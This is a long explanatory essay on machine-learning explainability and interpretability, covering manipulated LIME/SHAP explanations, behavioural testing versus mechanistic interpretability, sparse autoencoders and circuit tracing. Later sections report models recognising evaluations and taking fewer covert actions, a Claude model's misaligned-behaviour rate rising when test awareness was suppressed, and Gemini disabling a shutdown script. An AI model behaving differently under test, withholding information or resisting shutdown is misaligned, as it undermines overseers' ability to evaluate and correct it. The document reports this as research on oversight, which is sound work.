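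Checking particular cases is harder when there are thousands of input variables, because nobody can try every combination. These checks also show only what the model would decide, not how it would decide. Schuster and Boge (2025) argue that a trustworthy explanation must also reflect the relevant processes behind a prediction. Fleisher could accept that wording, but only if "relevant" excludes most of the network's arithmetic.

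### Manipulation, disagreement and impossibility

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model's owner can decide where the errors in its explanations fall. They built biased models for which LIME and SHAP produced innocent-looking explanations that hid the most important input variable.

The attack exploits the altered copies. Suppose a lender wants to discriminate by race without an auditor noticing. Changing the answers on an application at random produces some unlikely applicants, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The lender can train its system to recognise such applications and apply a harmless rule to them, while deciding real applications by race. LIME's equation then mostly describes the harmless rule. It may fit the altered copies very well, so a high fidelity score on them would wrongly reassure the auditor.

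Using two explanation methods isn't a reliable defence. Sullivan reports that an attack designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP, but one designed for SHAP also affected LIME. In 2021 Slack and colleagues showed that a model's owner can manipulate counterfactual explanations as well. An auditor would have a better chance of catching the discrimination by comparing the lender's decisions on real applications from people of different races, which doesn't require an explanation of the model.

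These experiments show what a dishonest owner can do, not how often explanations of ordinary models go wrong. Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, describes two failures that involve no dishonesty. Kindermans and colleagues added the same constant to all the input data, a routine step that left the model's performance unchanged, and several explanation methods then attributed its predictions to the wrong inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues made pairs of images that looked identical to people and received the same label from the network but had very different explanations.

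Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that explanation methods often disagree with one another. The case of the man with four good answers shows how this can happen even when every method works as designed. SHAP gives each of his answers 14 percentage points of credit. A method that changes one answer at a time gives them no credit, because he still gets the loan whichever one changes. If LIME is limited to two of his answers, all six possible pairs fit equally well. Each result correctly answers some question, but a person who sees only one of them will probably take it as the reason for the decision.

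The most general result comes from Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved in 2024 that popular attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves. An example with one input variable partly shows why. Suppose one lender's score rises evenly from 0 to 1 as income goes from nothing to $100,000, while another's falls evenly from 1 to 0. If every income in that range is equally common, both scores average 0.5, and both lenders give 0.5 to an applicant who earns $50,000. With a single input, SHAP reports the gap between her score and the average, which is zero in both cases. Yet a pay rise would raise her score with the first lender and lower it with the second.

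Recalculating her score with a higher income would answer the question at once. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise found that methods designed for a particular question can do much better than general-purpose ones. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) uses this finding to defend carefully chosen explanations but gives up on general-purpose ones. That seems the right lesson, though it makes the defence much narrower. An applicant usually receives one explanation, produced by a method the lender picked without knowing what she wants to find out.

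Better methods may also require a lot of computation. Oh cites proofs by Bassan and colleagues that finding explanations both readable and faithful is typically NP-hard or worse, except for very restricted kinds of model.

### Explanations as tools

Sullivan proposes using several explanations together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond for different purposes. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals might each reveal something the others miss. But nobody has a good rule for combining them when they conflict, and several explanations at once can overwhelm a reader. She thinks the approach may suit only engineers auditing a model.

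Páez would rely less on explanations of single decisions. He prefers what he calls toy surrogate models, which are decision trees or rule lists that approximate the whole black box and are small enough for a layperson to follow. Unlike Fleisher, Páez denies that such models are idealisations in Strevens's sense. Strevens requires an idealised model to identify the factors that make the difference, but many surrogates that rely on different input variables can approximate a black box equally well, much as Breiman's competing equations fitted the same data. Páez concludes that a surrogate is valuable for what it helps people do with the black box, such as predicting its decisions or working out how to change one.

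In one of his examples, Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a random forest that rated patients' risk of type 2 diabetes. The tree was less accurate than the forest, but people identified high-risk groups more successfully with it than with a rule list.

His other main examples support Rudin's position more than his own. Letham and colleagues built short decision lists for predicting strokes, and Jung and colleagues built checklists for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Both groups fitted their models to the original data, not to a black box's outputs. Jung and colleagues' checklist used only age and past failures to appear in court, but on 165,000 cases it did as well as random forests with 64 input variables, so a court could use it instead of a black box that needs explaining.

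Oh defends approximate explanations in science, where people often care less about the model than about what it was trained to predict. The central idea, which Oh calls "bounded factivity", is that an explanation can be partly false if its users know its limits and test what they infer from it. The main example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreatic tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Researchers have long concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best-performing network relied more on other cell types and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distances and found that fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

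Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, reach a similar conclusion and insist that scientists make explanations testable. They describe a particle physics experiment in which Chang and colleagues removed the information about a physical quantity from a network's data. The network's performance collapsed, which showed that it had been using that information, but not how it had used it. García Carrillo (2026) similarly proposes that researchers use explanation methods to identify the relevant inputs and then gather evidence about those inputs, guided by theory.

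This is a good way to use an unreliable explanation, because a later experiment can expose its mistakes. But the experiment tests a claim about the pancreas, not the network. Fat cells would lie just as close to the islets even if the explanation were completely wrong about how the network made its predictions.

A defendant gets no such second check when an explanation wrongly attributes his high risk score to his age. The disputed claim is about the model itself, and often only the model's owner can test it. Oh acknowledges relying on a single case study and not having made "bounded" measurable, so a court couldn't yet use the idea to decide which explanations to accept. The argument also doesn't cover generative models, such as chatbots.

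## The case for testing a model instead of understanding it

Klein and colleagues got their evidence by measuring fat cells in the pancreas. They had used the explanation of their network only to decide where to look. Some philosophers and doctors go further and argue that good test results can make the explanation unnecessary.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential version of this argument in 2019. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. A randomised trial, which assigns treatment by chance and compares the groups, can show that a drug works without showing why.

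London adds that trusting a plausible explanation has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took it were more likely to develop the disease and to die.

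Doctors' judgement is also partly opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may not be able to say exactly how she weighed them, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones that moved her. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, uses the same comparison to defend scientists who rely on black boxes. A neuroradiologist can point to the plaques on a brain scan, describe her training and cite her record, but she can't report everything that led her to diagnose Alzheimer's. But Peters doesn't think a good record is enough. He also wants developers to monitor their models and supply reasonably faithful explanations.

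London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models could lead to more deaths, because a less accurate test misses more disease. In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked whether a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients should be illegal if a cancer patient's alternative is a human surgeon who cures 80%.

Most people would presumably say no, and Rudin's proposed rule wouldn't ban the AI surgeon either, since the rule applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well. The question also assumes that the cure rates are accurate. Suppose the trial left out a group that makes up a fifth of the hospital's patients, and the AI surgeon cures only 40% of them. Its overall cure rate is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, the same as that of a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients in both groups.

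### Other ways to get what explanations promise

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability is only a means to other ends, and that people can achieve each of those ends without it. Comparing a lender's real decisions across races, for example, can expose discrimination that LIME and SHAP miss.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to hospitals. They doubt that current methods can explain a model's output for one patient well enough to help a doctor decide what to do. They would rather developers validate models thoroughly, both where they built them and elsewhere. Ghassemi still thinks explanations can help people audit a system for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of her talks. An auditor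 can look at thousands of cases and investigate anything odd, whereas a doctor treating one patient has to decide whether to believe a single explanation.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that to be justified in believing a black box's diagnosis, a doctor needs evidence that the process behind it is reliable. This evidence can include formal checks of the software, tests of whether small changes upset its results, its past successes and failures, and expert judgement. They also hold that a justified belief in the diagnosis doesn't by itself justify acting on it, because ethical questions remain, such as those about the patient's wishes.

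Durán and Jongsma define a reliable model as one that is more likely to be correct than an unreliable one. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, finds this definition too vague to apply. If the old model was right 52% of the time, a new one that is right 55% of the time might qualify. A hospital would need to know how accurate a model must be, and on which patients.

### The X-ray network that could tell hospitals apart

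Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how misleading an ordinary test can be. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested it on other patients from the same two places. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUC was 0.931 on these patients but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

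The explanation is largely that pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of X-rays were positive, than at the NIH, where 1.2% were. About 91% of the positive X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the negative ones came from the NIH. A rule that ignores the patient's lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would therefore get most positive-negative pairs right. Zech and colleagues calculated that it would score 0.861.

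This shortcut is useless within a single hospital, where the same network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). So the network had never been as good at finding pneumonia as 0.931 suggested, even before it was tested on the Indiana X-rays. The Indiana score is imprecise, since only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

An experiment by Zech and colleagues supports this account. They first selected patients so that 5% had pneumonia at each of two hospitals, Mount Sinai and the NIH. A network trained on these patients scored 0.739 at the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they changed the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the resulting network scored 0.899 at the two hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. Anyone choosing between the networks by the usual test, their scores at the training hospitals, would have picked the one that did worse in Indiana.

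Another network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from both hospitals. Heatmaps showed that it relied partly on a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, although most parts of the image were enough to identify the hospital. The images therefore contained plenty of cues to the hospital, though this doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the token.

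Defenders of testing can accept all of this. A test at an outside hospital exposed the problem, and Zech and colleagues recommend more such tests. But they also describe a mistake that outside tests could miss. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network might learn to look for the tube. It could then do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. A test on untreated patients would reveal this, but someone would first have to suspect that the network relies on the tube, and even a crude explanation could raise that suspicion.

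London discusses a similar case. Caruana and colleagues found that a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. It would be dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who could do without that care. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight on asthma. London thinks they should instead have used the model only to predict who dies under standard treatment, which was the question its data could answer. This is good advice, but it is easier to follow once someone has noticed the asthma pattern, which is easy to do with a readable model.

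### Grote's defence of interpretable models

Grote's main objection to London is that trial results carry over better for drugs than for models. If a drug trial includes the relevant groups of patients, doctors can often expect a similar effect elsewhere. A model may fail at another hospital in the same city because the cameras differ or the staff label their data differently. Grote cites a network for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. When Beede and colleagues studied its use in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because they were taken in poor lighting. More varied training data would help, but privacy rules make medical data hard to collect.

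He also worries that a doctor who doesn't know which findings produced a diagnosis can't easily tell when to overrule it, and so may end up deferring to the model.

Grote therefore favours interpretable models in clinical medicine, with conditions. He doubts that decision trees or regression formulas can match the best neural networks on medical images, so he prefers networks with some readable parts. Barnett and colleagues, who include Rudin, built one that compares suspicious areas of a mammogram with stored examples. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote concedes that it was unclear how an unrestricted network would compare, and that nobody had yet shown that the design reduces doctors' mistakes. If interpretable models prove less accurate, he would still prefer a stable model to one that is brilliant in some conditions and terrible in others. But a hospital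 could only find out whether a model is stable by running the same kind of trial that London recommends.

### When nobody sees the right answer

Testing works best when the right answer eventually becomes available. A specialist can examine a patient whose eye scan a network has graded, and a hospital can keep checking the network's results after adopting it. The argument from aspirin fits such cases well, particularly if staff can catch mistakes before they do much harm.

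A lender is in a worse position because it sees only whether the people it approved repaid. If its model wrongly refuses a whole group, its records won't show that those people would have repaid. A court that keeps a defendant in jail likewise never learns whether he would have committed a crime if released. Testing the model on people who were approved or released may therefore be weak evidence of how well it works for everyone else.

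Some people also need an explanation of the decision in their own case. COMPAS's predictions were correct for 66% of people in Broward County, but Glenn Rodríguez couldn't learn from this figure whether the error on his form had changed his score. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, notes that the law requires some decisions to be explainable, which rules out a black box however well it performs. Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions like these, especially when a short rule predicts just as well.

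### Testing large models

Another argument for testing is that a language model may have no short explanation. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make this argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), where they compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, so a complete explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If such an explanation were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. They quote Hinton's 2018 remark that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in a photograph, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

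This argument is strong against a short account of everything a model does, but weaker against explanations of particular behaviours, which don't need to describe the rest of the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott are sceptical of these too. They cite a 2023 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers spent months finding components involved in one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components explained the model's performance less well.

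Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to study patterns of activity spread across many units, and to use them to detect or change traits such as honesty. They don't recommend relying on behavioural tests alone. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is closer to the pure testing view. It argues that running a complex agent in an environment is generally the most efficient way to predict what it will do there. This method doesn't help if the first serious failure would be a disaster.

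Behavioural testing has the better practical record so far, as Potts (2025), an interpretability researcher, acknowledges in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to analyse the network's internals. If Potts had to assess a model's risks today, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise, so he would also invest in interpretability.

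Tests can miss rare failures. Hendrycks and Hiscott criticize short explanations for a similar weakness, that they leave out unusual cases, where much of the danger lies. If *n* randomly chosen conversations contain no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean conversations, that is one in 1,000. A model that has a million conversations a day could then give 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

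Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked language models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Later that year, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that recognising a test changes what models do. Models took fewer covert actions, such as withholding information from users, when their written reasoning mentioned that they were being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 warned that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often.

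Aspirin cannot detect a clinical trial, so London's comparison fails here. How much this matters depends on what the testers want to learn. A company that wants accurate summaries can compare a random sample of the model's everyday work with the original documents, so there is no separate test for the model to recognise. But to find out whether a model would sabotage its developer's work if given the chance, testers have to stage the opportunity, and a clean result means little if the model can tell it was staged.

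## The case for taking a trained large model apart

Anthropic faced this problem in 2025 when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions. The measured rate had dropped to 0%, but Sonnet had also become much better at recognising tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes what Anthropic's researchers did next. They recorded the network's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user", and took the difference. They then repeated the tests while subtracting that difference from the activations. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

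The 8% figure is rough, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem and could have disturbed Sonnet's behaviour in other ways. Still, the researchers learned something the ordinary tests had missed, without retraining Sonnet or replacing it with a simpler model.

Mechanistic interpretability starts from the idea that training has built meaningful parts into a network. If so, a developer can keep the network's accuracy and still get a readable account of it by finding those parts and working out how they interact. This account would be a post-hoc explanation, which Rudin distrusts, but it would describe the network's computation rather than just imitate its outputs.

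### More features than neurons

Some parts of trained networks have a meaning that people can recognize. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recounts that Zeiler and Fergus found edge detectors in the early layers of an image network in 2014. A year later, Karpathy and colleagues found single units in language networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

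Most units, also called neurons, are harder to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has to represent more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons and uses each neuron for many features. In 2023 Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* that his team's research was focused on solving this problem.

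Suppose a network has two neurons and must represent three features: dogs, tax and Portuguese text. It can represent dogs by activating only the first neuron, tax by activating only the second, and Portuguese by activating both in the proportion 0.6 to 0.8. A passage that activates the Portuguese feature with strength 5 then gives the neurons activations of 3 and 4. Someone studying only the first neuron would find that it responds to both dogs and Portuguese.

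An English passage about dog licences might activate the dogs feature with strength 3 and the tax feature with strength 4. The neurons' activations would again be 3 and 4, so the rest of the network couldn't distinguish this passage from the Portuguese one. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once. Real networks have thousands of neurons, which leaves room for a great many features that overlap only slightly.

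### Undoing the mixture

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the features from the mixture. It takes the model's activations and rewrites them as a sum of a few features, each multiplied by its strength. Nobody tells it what the features are. Training finds them by minimising, over a large amount of text,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Here x is the list of the model's activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the first term is the sum of the squared differences between them. The z's are the n features' strengths, which are never negative, and λ sets the penalty for using the features. CORELS makes a similar trade between mistakes and rules, but its penalty depends on the number of rules rather than on a sum of strengths.

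The autoencoder could reconstruct the activations 3 and 4 perfectly as Portuguese with strength 5, or as dogs with strength 3 plus tax with strength 4. The penalties are 5λ and 7λ, so it would use Portuguese. That is usually sensible, since one feature is a simpler explanation than a coincidence of two, but it is wrong here because the passage is about dog licences.

Suppose a Portuguese passage mentions a dog in passing, which raises the activations to 3.5 and 4. If λ is 0.2, the best description is Portuguese at strength 4.94 and dogs at strength 0.44, with a squared error of about 0.01. If λ is 2, the best description is Portuguese alone at strength 4.3, and the squared error is 1.16. The larger penalty makes the description shorter, but it leaves out the dog and understates the Portuguese.

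Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided the understatement by dropping the penalty. Their version, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token (a word or part of a word) and sets the rest to zero. They used it on OpenAI's GPT-4, with up to 16 million features, and fitted a formula to the errors. By that formula, an autoencoder with 16 million features would leave about 30% of the variation in the activations unexplained with 32 features per token, and about 23% with 128. But on a smaller model, GPT-2, explanations of features as simple word patterns became less accurate when more features were active.

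According to the fitted formula, some error would remain however many features the autoencoder had, about 20% with 32 active features and 18% with 128. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected this. They suggest that some of the activity may be noise, or may have a structure that a sum of features can't capture. Whether the remaining error is harmless or important therefore can't be judged from its size alone.

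To measure how much the autoencoder's errors worsened GPT-4's predictions, researchers replaced the model's activations at one layer, five-sixths of the way through, with the 16-million-feature autoencoder's reconstruction. The altered GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a measure that other researchers had used. That measure compares using the reconstruction with deleting the layer's activations, which damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

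### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A list of active features describes the network's state at one point in its computation, but not how one state leads to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to follow these steps and applied it to a small 18-layer language model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

Both are transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer's attention components carry information from earlier words to later ones, and blocks of neurons called MLPs then process the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output instead of reconstructing its activations. Each feature in their version reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They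 then built a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs and leaving attention unchanged.

The best replacement for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the remaining predictions were fairly difficult. Because the model chooses among thousands of tokens, 50% is a much better result than it would be for a yes/no decision. But if the matches were independent, the replacement would match the original on ten such tokens in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

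To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct for what the transcoder misses by adding an error term at each block, equal to the difference between the original output and the transcoder's. They also hold attention fixed at the values the original model computed for that prompt. The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that its features are right, because the error terms would ensure it even if the features were random.

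The researchers then draw a graph of the computation. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and each link shows how much one node contributes to another. If a feature has a strength of 2 and its link to another feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1. Error terms have no links leading into them, so a trace stops when it reaches one.

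The graph for even a short prompt can contain millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes that matter least to the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, meaning it accounted for most of the important inputs to its nodes. The score fell to 0.70 with 55 nodes and to 0.58 with 27.

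These graphs are still hard to read, so the researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram, which is the version most people see. They deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour this diagram explains, because it leaves out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features for "this is a math problem".

One diagram shows how Haiku completes "36+59=". Some features respond to the last digits and others to the approximate sizes of the two numbers. On one path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates that the sum is around 92, and together the two paths lead to 95.

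The "6 plus 9" feature may look like an unnecessary step, but a single transcoder feature can't recognise a sum directly. It adds a contribution a(x) from the first number to a contribution b(y) from the second, and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose someone wants a feature that is active whenever the sum is 5, as it is for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. It is always true that

[a(1) + b(4)] + [a(2) + b(3)] = [a(1) + b(3)] + [a(2) + b(4)]

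If both totals on the left are above zero, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. The network can avoid this by recognising particular pairs first and then combining the results.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the diagram by changing features inside Haiku. Reversing the features for the final 6 suppressed the path for the last digit and hardly changed the estimate of the size, which matches the diagram. Haiku then answered 98, which would fit if it had used the other number's last digit twice (9 + 9). But when they reversed the features for the final 9, Haiku answered 91, while 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact wrong answers.

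An experiment like this is stronger evidence than matching outputs. The two-clause loan rule and the 16-row table give the same output for every applicant, but someone who could alter the program's parts would quickly find out which one it used.

### Where the traces fail

Addition is unusually easy to check, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. This showed that they had mislabelled some features when they looked only at examples from ordinary text. For example, they had mistaken a "6 plus 9" feature for one that represented any sum ending in 5. Such mistakes would be harder to catch in a feature connected with, say, refusing harmful requests, because nobody can list every possible input for it.

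According to Knowledge Atlas, a set of online notes on Anthropic's research, the graphs produced satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts. The published examples come from these successes. Anthropic also said that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, its May 2025 announcement of tools for tracing models with public weights.

Many of the method's failures involve attention, which it holds fixed and so doesn't explain. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph shows that Haiku answered B because of a feature on the tokens after "(B)", but it leaves out the only interesting part, which is how Haiku identified 1945 as correct.

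In another case, the researchers asked Haiku for password-stealing software in garbled letters, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text and represented such strange text poorly. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since people who want to misuse a model often write strange prompts.

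The steps in a graph may also differ from the steps the original model takes. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the corrected replacement and the original model and compared the effects. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Some of this mismatch comes from shortening the graph. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a seven-step chain of features, all for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. If Haiku strengthens the signal layer by layer, the shorter graph is an inaccurate account of how it works.

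### Whether the features belong to the model

Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no feature was active on all of them. Larger transcoders produced narrower features. They reproduce the model more accurately, but they can split what people regard as one idea into many features, which researchers then have to group by hand.

Features can also depend on chance, because an autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, and different numbers can produce different features from the same model. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found the results highly sensitive to starting values and settings.

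The features can still be useful. Breiman found many equations that used different variables and predicted almost equally well, and there may similarly be many ways to divide a network's activity into features. But an auditor who finds no feature for deception can't conclude much from that, since another run might have produced one.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations built from known features. They mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and measured how many each autoencoder recovered. When all the features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the features; one found three. The fourth, TopK, which Gao and colleagues used, recovered 99.9%.

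They then made some features much rarer than others, as they are in real text. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Features in a real network may be arranged in a way that makes them easier to find than these random ones. Still, an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well even when most of its features are wrong, and an auditor looking for rare dangerous behaviour needs the rarer features that these autoencoders missed.

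Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on two real language models while preventing them from learning properly. In some, they fixed the features' directions at random values or kept them close to those values. In others, they fixed at random the weights that determine when each feature is active. These restricted versions scored almost as well as normal ones:

| Measure | Restricted | Normal |
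|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of describing a feature in words | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a known concept with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison is somewhat less damning than it looks, because one of the restricted versions could still learn a good deal. That version, which came close to the normal autoencoders on reconstruction, let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random start. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so moving 37 degrees towards a real feature brings a direction far closer to it than chance would.

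A separate result agrees with the table, though. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the features autoencoders find in a transformer with random weights can be about as easy to describe as those they find in a trained one. A random network has learned nothing, but it may preserve patterns already in the text. A feature that is easy to describe may therefore reflect the text more than what the model has learned.

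*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) proposes new scores for autoencoders trained on an image model. These scores were much lower for random activations or an untrained autoencoder than for a trained one, while several older scores didn't reliably distinguish them. This suggests that trained autoencoders learn something, at least for images, and that some of the older tests were too weak to detect it.

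### Simple probes and unexpected discoveries

A linear probe is a simpler way to look inside a model. A researcher collects examples with and without some property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits a linear formula that uses the model's activations to tell them apart. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and expected a probe built from a few readable autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. The team had similarly poor results when it used autoencoders to make models forget information. Autoencoders also didn't beat the simple subtraction used on Sonnet 4.5.

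Nanda concludes that autoencoders generally perform worse than simpler methods when researchers already know what they are looking for, but work well for suggesting things nobody had thought of. His team credits autoencoders with helping to reveal a goal that researchers had hidden in a model, and with showing that models represent whether they have information about a person or thing.

This is an advantage over testing alone. In the chest-tube example, an autoencoder might find a feature for tubes, and the hospital would then know to test the network on patients without them.

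### Representations a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues report that Claude can put some of its internal representations into words and use them flexibly in reasoning. They call these representations the J-space, and were not looking for a complete list of features. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache locate the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. They had discussed the work with one of its authors before publication, and Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions.

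The researchers find these representations with a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a slight change in each input of a calculation changes each output. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, so the method at least doesn't depend on access to Claude.

*A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a summary of the findings, gives the example of "France". Once this representation is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what the summary calls its higher-order cognitive functions. This suggests that these representations help produce Claude's reasoning rather than merely accompany it.

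This readable account is more selective. It comes from the network's activations, so it doesn't rely on the model explaining itself honestly and completely. But according to the same summary, most of what a language model does, including fluent speech, grammar and simple factual recall, doesn't involve the J-space. If a bias in a lending decision worked as automatically as grammar, someone reading only the J-space might miss it.

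The J-space representations are also smaller in magnitude than others, which is a reason for caution about the autoencoder results. Reconstruction error gives most weight to large activations, so an autoencoder could score well even if it lost something small but essential to the model's reasoning.

### Two programmes

At the end of 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what it called pragmatic interpretability. It now starts from a safety problem, chooses a task on current models that would show progress on that problem, and tries the simplest methods first. One reason the team gives for the change is that it had spent months reducing the reconstruction error of autoencoders without knowing how small the error had to be or what a small improvement would make possible. It learned more once it began asking whether autoencoders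 helped with particular tasks.

Another reason is that simple methods have solved some real problems. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down while it was working through maths problems on a computer. This looked like self-preservation. Researchers read Gemini's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to state clearly that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. Written reasoning can leave out what drove an answer, but here the change of prompt provided separate evidence, and the researchers did not need to examine the model's activations.

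The team also thinks powerful AI may arrive fairly soon, while near-complete reverse engineering still looks far out of reach. It doesn't rule out that the older programme will succeed and wants some researchers to continue it.

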